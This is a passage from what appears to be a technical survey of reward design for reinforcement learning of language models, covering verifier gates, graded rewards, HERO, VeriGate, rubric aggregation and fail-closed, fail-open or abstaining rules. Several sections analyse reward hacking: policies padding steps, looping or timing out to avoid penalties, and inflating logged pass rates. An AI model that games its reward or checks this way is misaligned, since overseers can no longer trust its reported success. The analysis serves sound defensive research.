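Real criteria are rarely independent. A careful response tends to meet many of them together, so the share of silent groups is usually somewhat lower than independence would imply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, use an all-pass product to grade free-form work by AI agents and acknowledge that it makes the reward "exponentially sparse". Their design traces every failure to a named criterion, which helps a person repair the task, but the policy would still receive only the zero. They did not train a model on this reward.

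Silent groups are common with a single check too. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of GRPO over the data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7B model started at 41.7% and 79.2%. They also point out that such prompts can do harm if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When no answer in a group earns a reward, only the penalty updates the policy, and it can undo what the policy has learned.

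The weighted sum from the previous section would provide a training signal even when the gate is closed, but it would also let style make up for failure. Three recent methods try to keep a graded signal while avoiding this problem.

### Ranking responses that got the same verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weaknesses of both kinds of verifier. On 750 responses to mathematics questions with awkward answer formats, the best rule-based checker tested accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

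Their method, HERO, splits each group into the responses that the checker accepted and those that it rejected. Within each class it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With s for the rescaled score, the rewards are

rejected: −α + 2α × s

accepted: (1 − β) + 2β × s

With α and β at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so no score from the reward model can raise a rejected response above an accepted one.

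When a group contains both accepted and rejected rollouts, the reward model changes their advantages only slightly. Suppose the checker accepts two of eight rollouts and the reward model gives the other six evenly spaced scores. With the checker alone, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. With the reward model added, the accepted rollouts get +1.84 and +1.61, and the rejected ones get between −0.46 and −0.69.

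If the checker rejects all eight responses, only the reward model's scores distinguish them. With evenly spaced scores, the best failure gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53 whatever the value of α, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. HERO therefore keeps the reward model from overriding the checker when verdicts differ, but when they are all the same, it depends on the reward model as heavily as a weighted sum would.

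HERO also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The division would cancel this weight too, so the weight can only have an effect if the training code applies it after the division or skips the division.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with each of its two components. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two with answers that a program cannot check reliably. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

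| Training problems | Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up only | none | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
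| Mixed | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

On a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, HERO beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points in every comparison. Weighted sums of the same two rewards did much worse than HERO on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks. They scored 60.2 to 61.4 depending on the weight, while the checker alone scored 61.0 and HERO scored 73.2. Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from grading the rejected responses. Grading only those, and giving every accepted response the same reward, raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 62.2 to 68.4.

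Training problems were labelled hard to check if generated solutions to them had failed the check, so the label probably includes some problems that were simply difficult. That would help explain why training on them with the checker alone left the policy scoring slightly lower on the easy benchmarks than it did at the start.

The reward model was easy to hack when used alone. On the hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and near zero by step 150. On easily checked problems, accuracy climbed to about 80% and stayed there. The table does not show the collapse, presumably because its figures come from earlier checkpoints.

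### Scaling the soft score by the main reward

HERO needs a pass-or-fail verdict to divide the group. In chat training, the main reward is often itself a continuous score, and a designer who wants to gate on it has to choose a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which avoids the threshold by multiplying:

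reward = R × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ mean length of the group)

When the main reward R is either 0 or 1, it acts as a gate, so a wrong answer gets 0 at any length. With α at 0.33, a correct answer gets 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average.

If R is continuous, the gate opens gradually as R rises. Halving an average-length response adds about 0.10 to the reward when R is 0.9 but only 0.01 when R is 0.1. The incentive to shorten responses therefore grows as the responses improve.

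Li, Lou and colleagues compared this soft gate with hard ones in chat training. The hard gates applied the same length penalty only to responses whose main reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried gave a lower main reward than training without length control, and responses became shorter than those of the untrained model. A threshold creates a jump in the reward because the penalty applies to a response just above it but not to one just below.

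The method improved mathematics and chat scores and shortened the output. GRPO in the table is the same training without length control. The AIME score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts, and the Arena-Hard score is a rating by a language-model judge.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Tokens per response | 13,213 | 11,079 | 7,923 |
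| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Tokens per response | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |

On code, the 7B model scored slightly lower than GRPO on LiveCodeBench (41.6 against 42.4) but used about 30% fewer tokens. In the chat runs, the reward model without length control encouraged padding. Qwen3-4B's responses more than doubled in length, and its score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, dropped from 40.1 to 33.9. With rescaling, the score rose to 44.1.

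Li, Lou and colleagues set the penalty strength α to the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. That value was 0.33 for mathematics and code but 0.00133 for chat, probably because chat scores within a group are close together, so even a small penalty can reorder them.

A gate does not make a badly scaled soft score safe, either. In one comparison, a 1.5B model was trained with an earlier method by Arora and Zanette, which penalises length only in correct answers but measures it in standard deviations of the group's lengths. On easy prompts all the lengths are similar, so a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. The model learned to skip essential steps, and at one setting its accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% without length control.

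Rescaling doesn't help when a pass-or-fail check leaves a group with no learning signal, because zero times any factor is still zero. It does address the part of the critics' complaint about continuous rewards, where a hard threshold would discard gradations already present in the main reward.

### Scoring the steps when every answer fails

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, addresses the silent groups. If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, training proceeds as in GRPO. If every answer is correct, the group still provides no training signal, since the policy has little left to learn from it. The method uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning, only when every answer is wrong.

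The method gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the response. It then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. For example, a group might contain two responses, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the other with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first response and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second, so the opening steps get advantages of +1.70 and +0.74. Both opening steps score 0.9, but the first gets a larger advantage because it leads to a better continuation.

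Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing from a trick that shifts or scales all these sums equally for a given prompt. The proof does not cover a trick that works in only some of the responses, such as adding steps. Ten mediocre steps scored 0.5 each give the first step a sum of 5, while three excellent steps scored 0.9 each give it 2.7, so the rule seems to favour long responses.

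They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. The averages below are calculated from the scores they report on six mathematics benchmarks. The table also lists separate scores for two of these, GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and AMC, which consists of competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | AMC | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, checker only | 71.1 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
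| DAPO, checker only | 71.5 | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, checker only | 71.8 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| Process model only, one score per response | 31.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| The same score, in all-wrong groups only | 71.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step scores on every prompt | 67.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The fourth row multiplies the step scores into one reward for the whole response, without using the checker. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a change from 71.11 to 31.16 on GSM8K. The figures come from two separately trained models, one rewarded by the checker and one by the process model, so they do not show a fall during a single run. The hacking itself is well supported. In runs on hard prompts, the process model's score rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely moved. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be long, with many neatly labelled steps.

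Using the same flawed score only in all-wrong groups brought GSM8K back to 71.0. This is the clearest evidence in the comparison that a soft score's effect depends on when it is applied as well as how good it is. Adding the checker's reward to the step scores on every prompt brought no consistent improvement at any of several weights.

The process model did no such damage to the 7B model, which scored 92.0 on GSM8K, against 92.3 when trained with the checker. Its average across six benchmarks was about one point lower than with the checker. Agrawal and colleagues trained the 7B model by adjusting a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much training could change it, so size is not the only possible explanation.

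VeriGate's gains are smaller than the advertised 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. The average score rose by 3.0 points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 points for the 7B model. The 7B model's 50% relative gain on AIME amounts to one more problem solved out of 30. At 1.5B, Dr. GRPO, which needs no process model, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

A further experiment used only the 2,969 MATH prompts on which the 1.5B model still earned no reward after one pass of GRPO. Training on these prompts with the checker alone gave a GSM8K score of 49.4, compared with 64.5 for the process model alone and 68.0 for VeriGate. So even a hackable score can help when almost no answers pass the check. Training with the process model led to habits that helped on easier problems, but the share of correct answers on the hard prompts themselves stayed close to zero under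 all three rewards.

### How adding up the scores changes the ranking

A graded reward produces a signal in nearly every group, but it is useful only if the better responses rank higher. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way a program adds up rubric scores can change the ranking even when the judge is right about every criterion.

Their judge is a language model that answers yes or no for each criterion, and its score is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They define a criterion's reward gain as its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. The judge is more decisive about some criteria than others, so the gains differ. A criterion with weight w and gain Δ influences the reward in proportion to w × Δ, so equal weights do not give equal influence.

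Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 4 and 4. Response A meets only the last two, and response B meets only the first. If the judge's scores match its averages, B's total is 12 points higher than A's. Counting yes-or-no verdicts instead would put A ahead, two to one.

When Fan and colleagues equalised the gains with Mistral-7B as the judge, using correct labels to measure each gain, the share of groups that the rewards ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion. Unequal gains also help whenever the better response happens to meet the high-gain criteria. Pairs in which the imbalance favoured the better response were ordered correctly 99.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for pairs in which it favoured the worse one.

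They propose clipping instead. For each group, the program divides all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. This prevents one extreme score from outweighing several moderate ones. The table shows the share of groups ranked entirely correctly on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion.

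| Score for each criterion | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen3.6-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 62.8% |
| Probability of yes | 74.6% | 85.1% |
| Clipped score | 77.2% | 85.4% |

Yes-or-no verdicts score poorly largely because they create ties, which the measure counts as errors whenever one response meets more criteria. In training, a tie removes the signal about which response is better but does not favor the worse one. On the easier test of whether the top-ranked response is best or tied for best, yes-or-no verdicts from the larger judge scored 95.0%, close to the 96.2% for raw scores.

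Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5 and on clipped scores to 52.2, averaged over three runs each. The comparison did not include yes-or-no verdicts or a gate. An all-pass gate would rarely have rewarded a response, since a policy that meets each of 32 independent criteria 90% of the time meets them all in 3.4% of its responses.

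This evidence concerns criteria where meeting one may make up for failing another. The correct ranking is defined by how many criteria each response meets, so a response that fails the one essential criterion can still rank first.

### How gates can get their first success

Supporters of gates reply that how often a group contains no passing response depends on the starting policy and on how many requirements the designer calls hard. Two groups in five had no pass only when the reward was the product of all ten criteria. If two of the ten are essential and the rest go into a soft score, a policy that meets each criterion 80% of the time passes the gate in 64% of its responses. A group of eight then contains no pass about three times in 10,000.

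Supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning raises the model's starting success rate. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 2,000 of each model's own responses, keeping only those that reached the correct answer, stayed in English and stopped properly. They did this mainly for stability, because the untrained models mixed languages or carried on after answering, but it also raised OctoThinker's average on the easily checked benchmarks from 16.9 to 33.3. In the ten-criterion example, a warm-up that raises the pass rate on each criterion from 80% to 90% cuts the share of groups with no success from 40% to 3%. This kind of warm-up needs some correct responses to begin with, from the model or elsewhere.

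Partial credit can also go inside the check. A program that fails to compile or deletes files still gets 0, but any other program gets the fraction of tests it passes. The grades then measure progress on the requirement itself. Easy tests are a risk. If four of ten tests expect an empty list, a program that always returns an empty list gets 0.4 and scores higher than an honest attempt that passes three.

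A curriculum changes the prompts but not the reward. Tian and colleagues note that developers routinely discard tasks the policy always passes or always fails, and that other researchers have found the training signal strongest at intermediate pass rates. A curriculum should return to the hard prompts it discards, though, because Agrawal and colleagues found that one pass over MATH made, on balance, about one in eight of the small model's zero-reward prompts solvable.

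These remedies suit requirements that the policy already meets occasionally, or could meet after some preparation. The arithmetic for them is sound, but it doesn't show how partial credit or a curriculum would compare with HERO or VeriGate in training. On prompts the policy never solves, the designer has to use a soft score or accept having no training signal. A soft score is worth using there if it can distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. A score for brevity can't do this, but a process model or reward model sometimes can. In groups with both passing and failing responses, Tao and colleagues found that the median chance of AceMath-7B-RM ranking a correct response above an incorrect one was 92%, but in about one group in seven it did hardly better than chance. Agrawal and colleagues found that their process model matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less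 well on DAPO-MATH, where groups with no training signal are most common and the policy would therefore depend most on the soft score.

Grading is also safer when a check is too weak to act as a gate. Gupta and Joshi describe some pipelines that have no reference answer and reward agreement with the policy's most common answer. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the right answer, and an unreliable tool accepts only one rollout, which is wrong. If only accepted rollouts count as votes, the wrong answer wins. If acceptance instead doubles a rollout's vote, the right answer wins five votes to four even if all three wrong rollouts agree.

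Whether to rank failures also depends on the type of requirement. A wrong proof may be a step towards a correct one, so it makes sense to rank failed proofs by how promising they are. But ranking failures is harmful when the requirement is a prohibition, such as no dangerous content. In a group of eight dangerous answers, HERO's formula would give the highest reward to the one the reward model scores highest, and the policy would learn to write dangerous answers more skilfully. It is better for that group to provide no training signal. Prohibitions seldom lead to sparse rewards anyway, because a refusal usually satisfies them.

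## What to pay when no verdict arrives: fail closed, fail open or abstain

Gates and graded rewards both depend on a verdict, but a verifier doesn't always return one. When it doesn't, the training code can fail closed by recording a failure, fail open by recording a pass or basing the reward on weaker evidence, or abstain by excluding the rollout. The best choice depends largely on whether the policy can learn to prevent the verifier from returning a verdict.

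### Why verdicts go missing

The policy can itself prevent a verdict in several ways. It can leave out the box from which the checker reads the answer, or put something in the box that the checker cannot parse. It can keep reasoning until it reaches the token limit without giving an answer. In code, it can write a loop that never terminates. None of this takes skill, so training can easily make these failures more common if they are rewarded.

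The equipment can also prevent a verdict. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the policy's code runs, may crash or run short of memory because of other jobs on the same machine. Formal proof adds more points of failure. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) uses one model to translate a problem and its proposed answer into a formal statement, a second to check the translation and a third to search for a proof in Lean. The first model produced a statement that Lean could read for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems, but for only 66.7% of AIME 2025 competition problems. The search may also run out of attempts before it finds a proof. With 16 attempts per statement, the pipeline confirmed 87.6% of correct answers on MATH-500. Raising the limit to 64 increased this to 91.1% but doubled the time.

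Some failures to return a verdict can come from either the verification system or the response. A judge may return an unreadable grade because of its own sampling or because text in the response disrupted it. A symbolic comparison may time out because the server is busy or because the policy left its answer as a page of unsimplified algebra. A program may also time out because it is slow, even if it is correct.

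Running the verifier again separates many of these cases. If random faults affect 2% of runs, a second run reduces the share without a verdict to 0.04%, while an endless loop times out every time. Random faults should stay about equally common throughout training, so a steady rise in missing verdicts suggests that the policy is causing them. The reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi recommend for training studies includes the rate of invalid responses.

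### The same group under three rules

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one prompt. Three pass, two fail and three time out. A pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Rule | Pass | Fail | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Fail open | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Abstain | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

To abstain properly, the code has to calculate the mean and standard deviation from only the five rollouts with verdicts. If it records a 0 for each timeout, calculates the advantages and only then removes the timeouts, each pass keeps an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. These add up to +2.32 instead of zero, and the wrong programs get a smaller penalty than they should.

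The main argument for failing closed is that the policy can never gain by breaking the check. Failing closed also suits cases where the time limit is itself a requirement, since a program that takes an hour to sort a list isn't much use even if its output is right. It does no harm when the sandbox fails for the whole group, because all eight rewards are then zero and so are the advantages.

Failing open makes most sense when nearly all responses are correct and faults are rare. The more reliably the policy solves a prompt, the more failing closed penalizes a correct response that hits a fault. Suppose seven of eight programs are correct and the sandbox crashes on one of the correct ones. Failing closed gives that program an advantage of −1.73, the same as the wrong program. Failing open gives it +0.38, the same as the other correct programs.

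Abstaining avoids recording a verdict when none was reached. A crashed sandbox provides no evidence about the program, so the update shouldn't make that program more or less likely.

If faults are random, the three rules are closer than they appear in the table. Suppose faults remove a share t of verdicts and the verifier is otherwise perfect. Failing closed then rejects a share t of the correct responses, failing open accepts a share t of the incorrect ones, and J is 1 − t in both cases. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are therefore 1 − t times what they would be without faults. Abstaining gives the same average in a large group, because a share 1 − t of the responses get their full advantage and the rest get 0, but it adds less noise. When half the responses are correct, random faults add about half as much variance to the advantages under abstention as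 under either other rule.

The choice matters much more when the policy can cause the timeouts. If the verifier fails open, a program that loops forever gets the same +0.58 as a correct one and is far easier to write. On a hard prompt where one of eight programs loops and the other seven are wrong, the looping program gets +2.65. A policy might well exploit this, as Li and colleagues' smaller model did when programs that exited immediately earned a reward.

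Abstaining also protects such a policy, though less obviously. In the example, a wrong program gets −1.22 and a looping one gets 0, so the policy avoids the penalty by looping where it would otherwise fail. If both wrong programs turn into loops, the group has three passes and five timeouts. The three remaining verdicts are then identical, so the update changes nothing. The policy can keep looping in five of eight attempts while the logged pass rate is 100%. Failing closed would still give each loop −0.77.

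Failing closed does harm when something other than the program caused the missing verdict. If the three timeouts in the example came from an overloaded machine and all three programs were correct, half of the correct programs get the same penalty as the wrong ones. The harm is lasting if the fault affects one type of solution more than others. For example, a correct method that needs a lot of memory will crash more often on a crowded server, and training will steer the policy away from it even though it would work well for a user.

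Failing closed scores timeouts as if none would have passed, and failing open scores them as if all would have. Abstaining is roughly equivalent to giving each timeout the average reward of the rollouts with verdicts, 0.6 in the example, because a rollout at the mean gets an advantage of 0. A designer can estimate how many timeouts would have passed by rerunning a sample of them with a much longer limit. If 5% pass, failing closed is nearly right, and if 60% pass, abstaining is. This check needs repeating during training because the pass rate changes if the policy learns to produce timeouts.

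### Responses that reach the token limit

When a response is truncated at the token limit, it is hard to tell whether the policy wrote too much or the designer set the limit too low. One response may stop a line before the correct answer, while another may have repeated the same sentence for thousands of tokens. A penalty for truncation treats both the same. It can also give nearly identical responses very different rewards. Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct solution of 3,990 tokens earns the full reward, but the same solution with 20 more tokens earns nothing.

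The alternative is to abstain on truncated responses by masking them. The paper that introduced DAPO is the source of the earlier point that penalising them adds noise to the reward. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a later paper that Gupta and Joshi cite, found that masking helped with a short token limit but not with a long one.

A likely explanation is that short and long limits cut off different kinds of responses. A short limit interrupts a lot of sound reasoning, so a penalty trains the policy to stop reasoning early on problems that need more work. A response that still hasn't finished under a long limit is more likely to have gone wrong, and masking it removes a warranted penalty. If this explanation is right, the better rule can change during a single run when the developer raises the limit in stages.

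Masking also wastes computation, because truncated responses are the longest. If three of eight responses reach a 32,000-token limit and the other five average 8,000, the masked responses account for 71% of the tokens generated for that prompt.

A program can detect some of the clearest failures, such as a response that repeats itself in a loop, so training code could penalise loops and mask the other truncated responses. Yu and colleagues' system gives 0 to both, which is reasonable where the length limit is a hard requirement, because a user would never see the rest of the answer either.

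### Different rules for different causes

Some training systems already use more than one rule. In *Who Teaches Which Token?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) train small models to answer scientific questions with a rubric. Each criterion has its own verifier, such as a numerical comparison, a symbolic equivalence test or a language-model judge. The system abstains when its tools run out of time. If the symbolic test times out, it returns "unknown", and the code leaves that criterion out of the reward. The code also leaves out any criterion still unscored when a response has used up its verification time. But the system fails closed when a response has no boxed final answer, giving it 0 for everything, because the policy could easily have supplied one.

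Leaving out a criterion has a different effect from leaving out a rollout. Xu and Zhang divide the weighted score by the total weight of the positive criteria, and they leave unknown criteria out of both sums. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the second and fails the third. If the test for the first times out, the response scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, whereas it would have scored 0.8 if it had met the first criterion and 0.3 if it had failed it.

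A response that would have failed the most important criterion therefore doubles its reward by causing a timeout. The rollout stays in the group, so its higher reward also raises its advantage, which cannot happen when the code removes the whole rollout. The policy could plausibly exploit symbolic tests this way because it writes the expression that the test has to simplify. A cap on the share of weight that can be missing would limit the gain.

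Xu and Zhang also use the verdicts to decide which of several specialist models may correct the student. A specialist may correct only on a criterion that the student's answer failed and its own answer met. Unknown verdicts don't count here either. Counting them as failures could let a specialist correct something the student got right, and counting them as passes could let it teach something it got wrong. If the code that assigns specialists has an internal error, it switches off their corrections for that response and training continues. Xu and Zhang call this "fail-open", but in the sense used here it is abstention, since the student gets no correction.

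The trained models scored highest on five of seven benchmarks at both sizes, 4B and 8B. The main comparisons varied the teacher and the words on which it trained the student, so the results don't show how much the treatment of timeouts mattered.

The number zero can also mean different things in different parts of a reward. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, train an agent that analyses data by running code and recording how each conclusion follows from the results. Its reward is the sum of three terms:

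- the share of code steps that run successfully, from 0 to 1
- the average verdict on the agent's recorded inferences, where a valid one earns 1 and an invalid one −0.5
- a judge's score for the final answer, from 0 to 1

A rollout that never submits an answer gets 0 for the last term, the lowest possible score, so that term fails closed. A rollout with no recorded inferences also gets 0 for the second term, but an invalid inference scores below 0 there. If the agent's inferences are valid less than a third of the time, it scores higher on that term by recording none. Training code that stores a 0 whenever a verdict is missing therefore fails closed only if 0 is the lowest possible score.

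The sum also weakens the first rule. Under the formula, an agent that runs harmless code, records valid inferences and never answers can earn 2. An agent that submits a poor answer worth 0.2, succeeds on 80% of its steps and averages 0.5 on its inference verdicts earns 1.5. Failing closed on one term removes only that term's reward, so it doesn't prevent stalling unless a missing answer also sets the other terms to zero.

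### When a proof attempt is inconclusive

Chen and colleagues compared several rules in training where missing verdicts were very common. Their method, JURY-RL, uses no reference answers. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the Lean pipeline tries to prove that the most common final answer is correct. If it succeeds, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. If it doesn't, there is no verdict. The pipeline never tries to prove an answer wrong, so it cannot return a failing verdict.

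Before training, the pipeline found no proof for 47.0% of the groups generated by Qwen2.5-7B, and late in training it still found none for 29.3%. Chen and colleagues tried four fallback rewards for these groups.

The first gives every rollout 0. The whole group lacks a verdict, so failing closed and abstaining have the same effect here, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The second fails open by rewarding the most common answer on the weaker evidence of a vote. The third rewards an answer chosen at random. The fourth, ResZero, withdraws support from the most common answer and ranks the remaining ones by how often they occur.

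ResZero uses α for the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer and a small constant c, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.01. For each remaining rollout, z is the share of the other remaining rollouts that gave the same answer. With z̄ for the average of z, the rewards are

most common answer: −c × α × (1 − α)

any other answer: α × (z − z̄) + c × α²

Suppose four of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. Then α is 0.5. Among the four rollouts that didn't answer 12, each one that answered 15 agrees with two of the other three, so its z is 2/3. The one that answered 20 agrees with none, so its z is 0, and z̄ is 0.5. If c is 0.01, each rollout's reward is −0.0025 for answering 12, +0.086 for 15 and −0.248 for 20. The rewards of all eight rollouts add up to zero.

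The advantages are −0.02 for the majority answer, +0.84 for the second most common and −2.42 for the rarest. Chen and colleagues describe ResZero as penalising the unproved majority, but in this group the update barely penalises it. The update mainly promotes the second most common answer and suppresses the rarest.

But if the remaining answers are all the same or all different, z equals z̄ for each of them, and only the terms with c are left. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, however small it is. If seven rollouts agree and one differs, the seven get −0.38 and the one gets +2.65, the exact reverse of what a reward for the majority would give. If all eight agree, every reward is 0, so ResZero can't discourage a unanimous wrong answer.

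This cancellation may explain why the policy's answers to each problem quickly became less varied with c at 0 but stayed varied at every positive value Chen and colleagues tried. They also intended α to strengthen the correction when a large majority lacks a proof, but α multiplies every term, so the division cancels it too.

### What the fallback rewards did

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, of which five test mathematics, two test code, one tests instruction following and one tests general knowledge.

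| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Proof, otherwise zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, otherwise random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer, no proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

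ResZero had the highest average of the four fallbacks on every model and roughly matched training with reference answers. Rewarding the majority answer seriously damaged both Qwen models. The smaller one's MATH-500 score fell from 46.9 before training to 41.2, and neither model solved any AIME problems.

Zero reward and majority reward were almost tied on Llama, at 30.63 and 30.55. Even reference answers improved this model by only 3.5 points, compared with 11.6 and 14.4 for the Qwen models, so there was little room for the rules to differ. Random rewards left Llama slightly below its starting score and were worse than zero reward on all three models, which shows that a signal in every group isn't enough if it carries no information.

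One comparison in the table raises doubts about the others. If the policy earns a reward for the majority answer with or without a proof, the proof has no effect on the reward. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the third and sixth rows therefore describe the same training method, yet their scores differ by 4.4 points on the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 on the larger. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a reinforced false consensus, but that should affect both rows equally. The difference must come from variation between runs or an implementation detail.

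ResZero's lead over zero reward is much smaller, at 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. The lead appears on three models, which is some evidence that it's real, but its size is uncertain. The case for ResZero is stronger when the policy gets several attempts. On the five mathematics benchmarks, Chen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 4 to 16 attempts was right. ResZero then led zero reward by 11.4 points on the smaller Qwen model, 4.2 on Llama and 2.7 on the larger Qwen model. By this measure, the smaller Qwen model and Llama scored lower after training with zero reward than before it. Zero reward's main fault may be that it makes the policy's answers less varied, which is hard to detect from a single attempt.

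### Wrong answers and unproved ones

An inconclusive proof can mean that the answer is wrong or that the pipeline failed to prove a correct one. The reported figures allow an estimate of how often each happens. On the training problems, the pipeline proved 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it proved were correct. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, the most common answer was correct in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% late in training. Combining these figures with the share of groups that had a proof gives the following breakdown.

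| Most common answer | Start | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved and correct | 44.8% | 59.8% |
| Proved but wrong | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Unproved but correct | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| Unproved and wrong | 40.9% | 21.2% |

At the start of training, about 13% of the unproved answers were correct, so withholding the reward was usually right, but by the end 28% were correct. A fallback that works against the most common answer therefore makes more mistakes as the policy improves, although it also applies to fewer groups. The proved but wrong answers probably come from mistranslated problems, and no fallback affects them because the pipeline treats them as passes.

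The remaining answers in a group are rarely better. In 7.6% of groups at the start, the most common answer was wrong and a less common one was right. At least 71% of the groups without a proof therefore contained no correct answer, and in those groups ResZero could only promote one wrong answer over another. Its benefit probably comes from keeping the policy from settling on one answer too early, which fits the larger gains over several attempts, and can't come mainly from finding the right answer. Trying to prove the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common made no visible difference to accuracy.

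A designer could separate wrong answers from unproved ones by having the prover also try to prove the proposal false. A successful disproof would count as a real failure, and the fallback would apply only when both searches ended without a result. The extra search would further slow a pipeline in which proving, with no results stored from earlier steps, already added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100.

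More attempts at a proof reduce the number of missing verdicts, but they made little difference to the trained policy's final accuracy. The pipeline proved only about 30% of the correct answers with a single attempt and nearly 90% with 16, yet validation accuracy ended up at a similar level. At the starting success rate, a single attempt would leave a correct majority answer unproved in roughly 36% of all groups, so the policy evidently reached that accuracy despite many missing verdicts on correct work. This may be partly because the penalty is small in mixed groups like the one with 12, 15 and 20, and there is none when all eight rollouts agree.

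## Passing doubtful cases to a stronger verifier

Failing closed and failing open both record a verdict that no verifier reached, and abstaining wastes the response. A developer can instead escalate the case by sending it to a verifier that takes more time or compute but is more likely to judge it correctly. Supporters of escalation regard the other rules as crude defaults, because many responses are hard only for the first verifier to judge. If the reference answer is 7/2 and a response ends with "three and a half", a symbolic checker may fail to parse the response, but a language model can easily tell that the two are equal.

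The second verifier can also overturn verdicts that the first one returned. This makes escalation useful for much more than timeouts and parsing errors, but it also allows the second verifier's mistakes to affect the reward.

### The order of the tiers

A typical system starts with the check that takes the least compute. It checks the format first, then runs a rule-based or symbolic answer checker, and then has a language model judge what the rules could not settle. People come last and can examine only a small sample, because training produces so many responses. Each step in the training runs of Cai and colleagues produced 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 questions.

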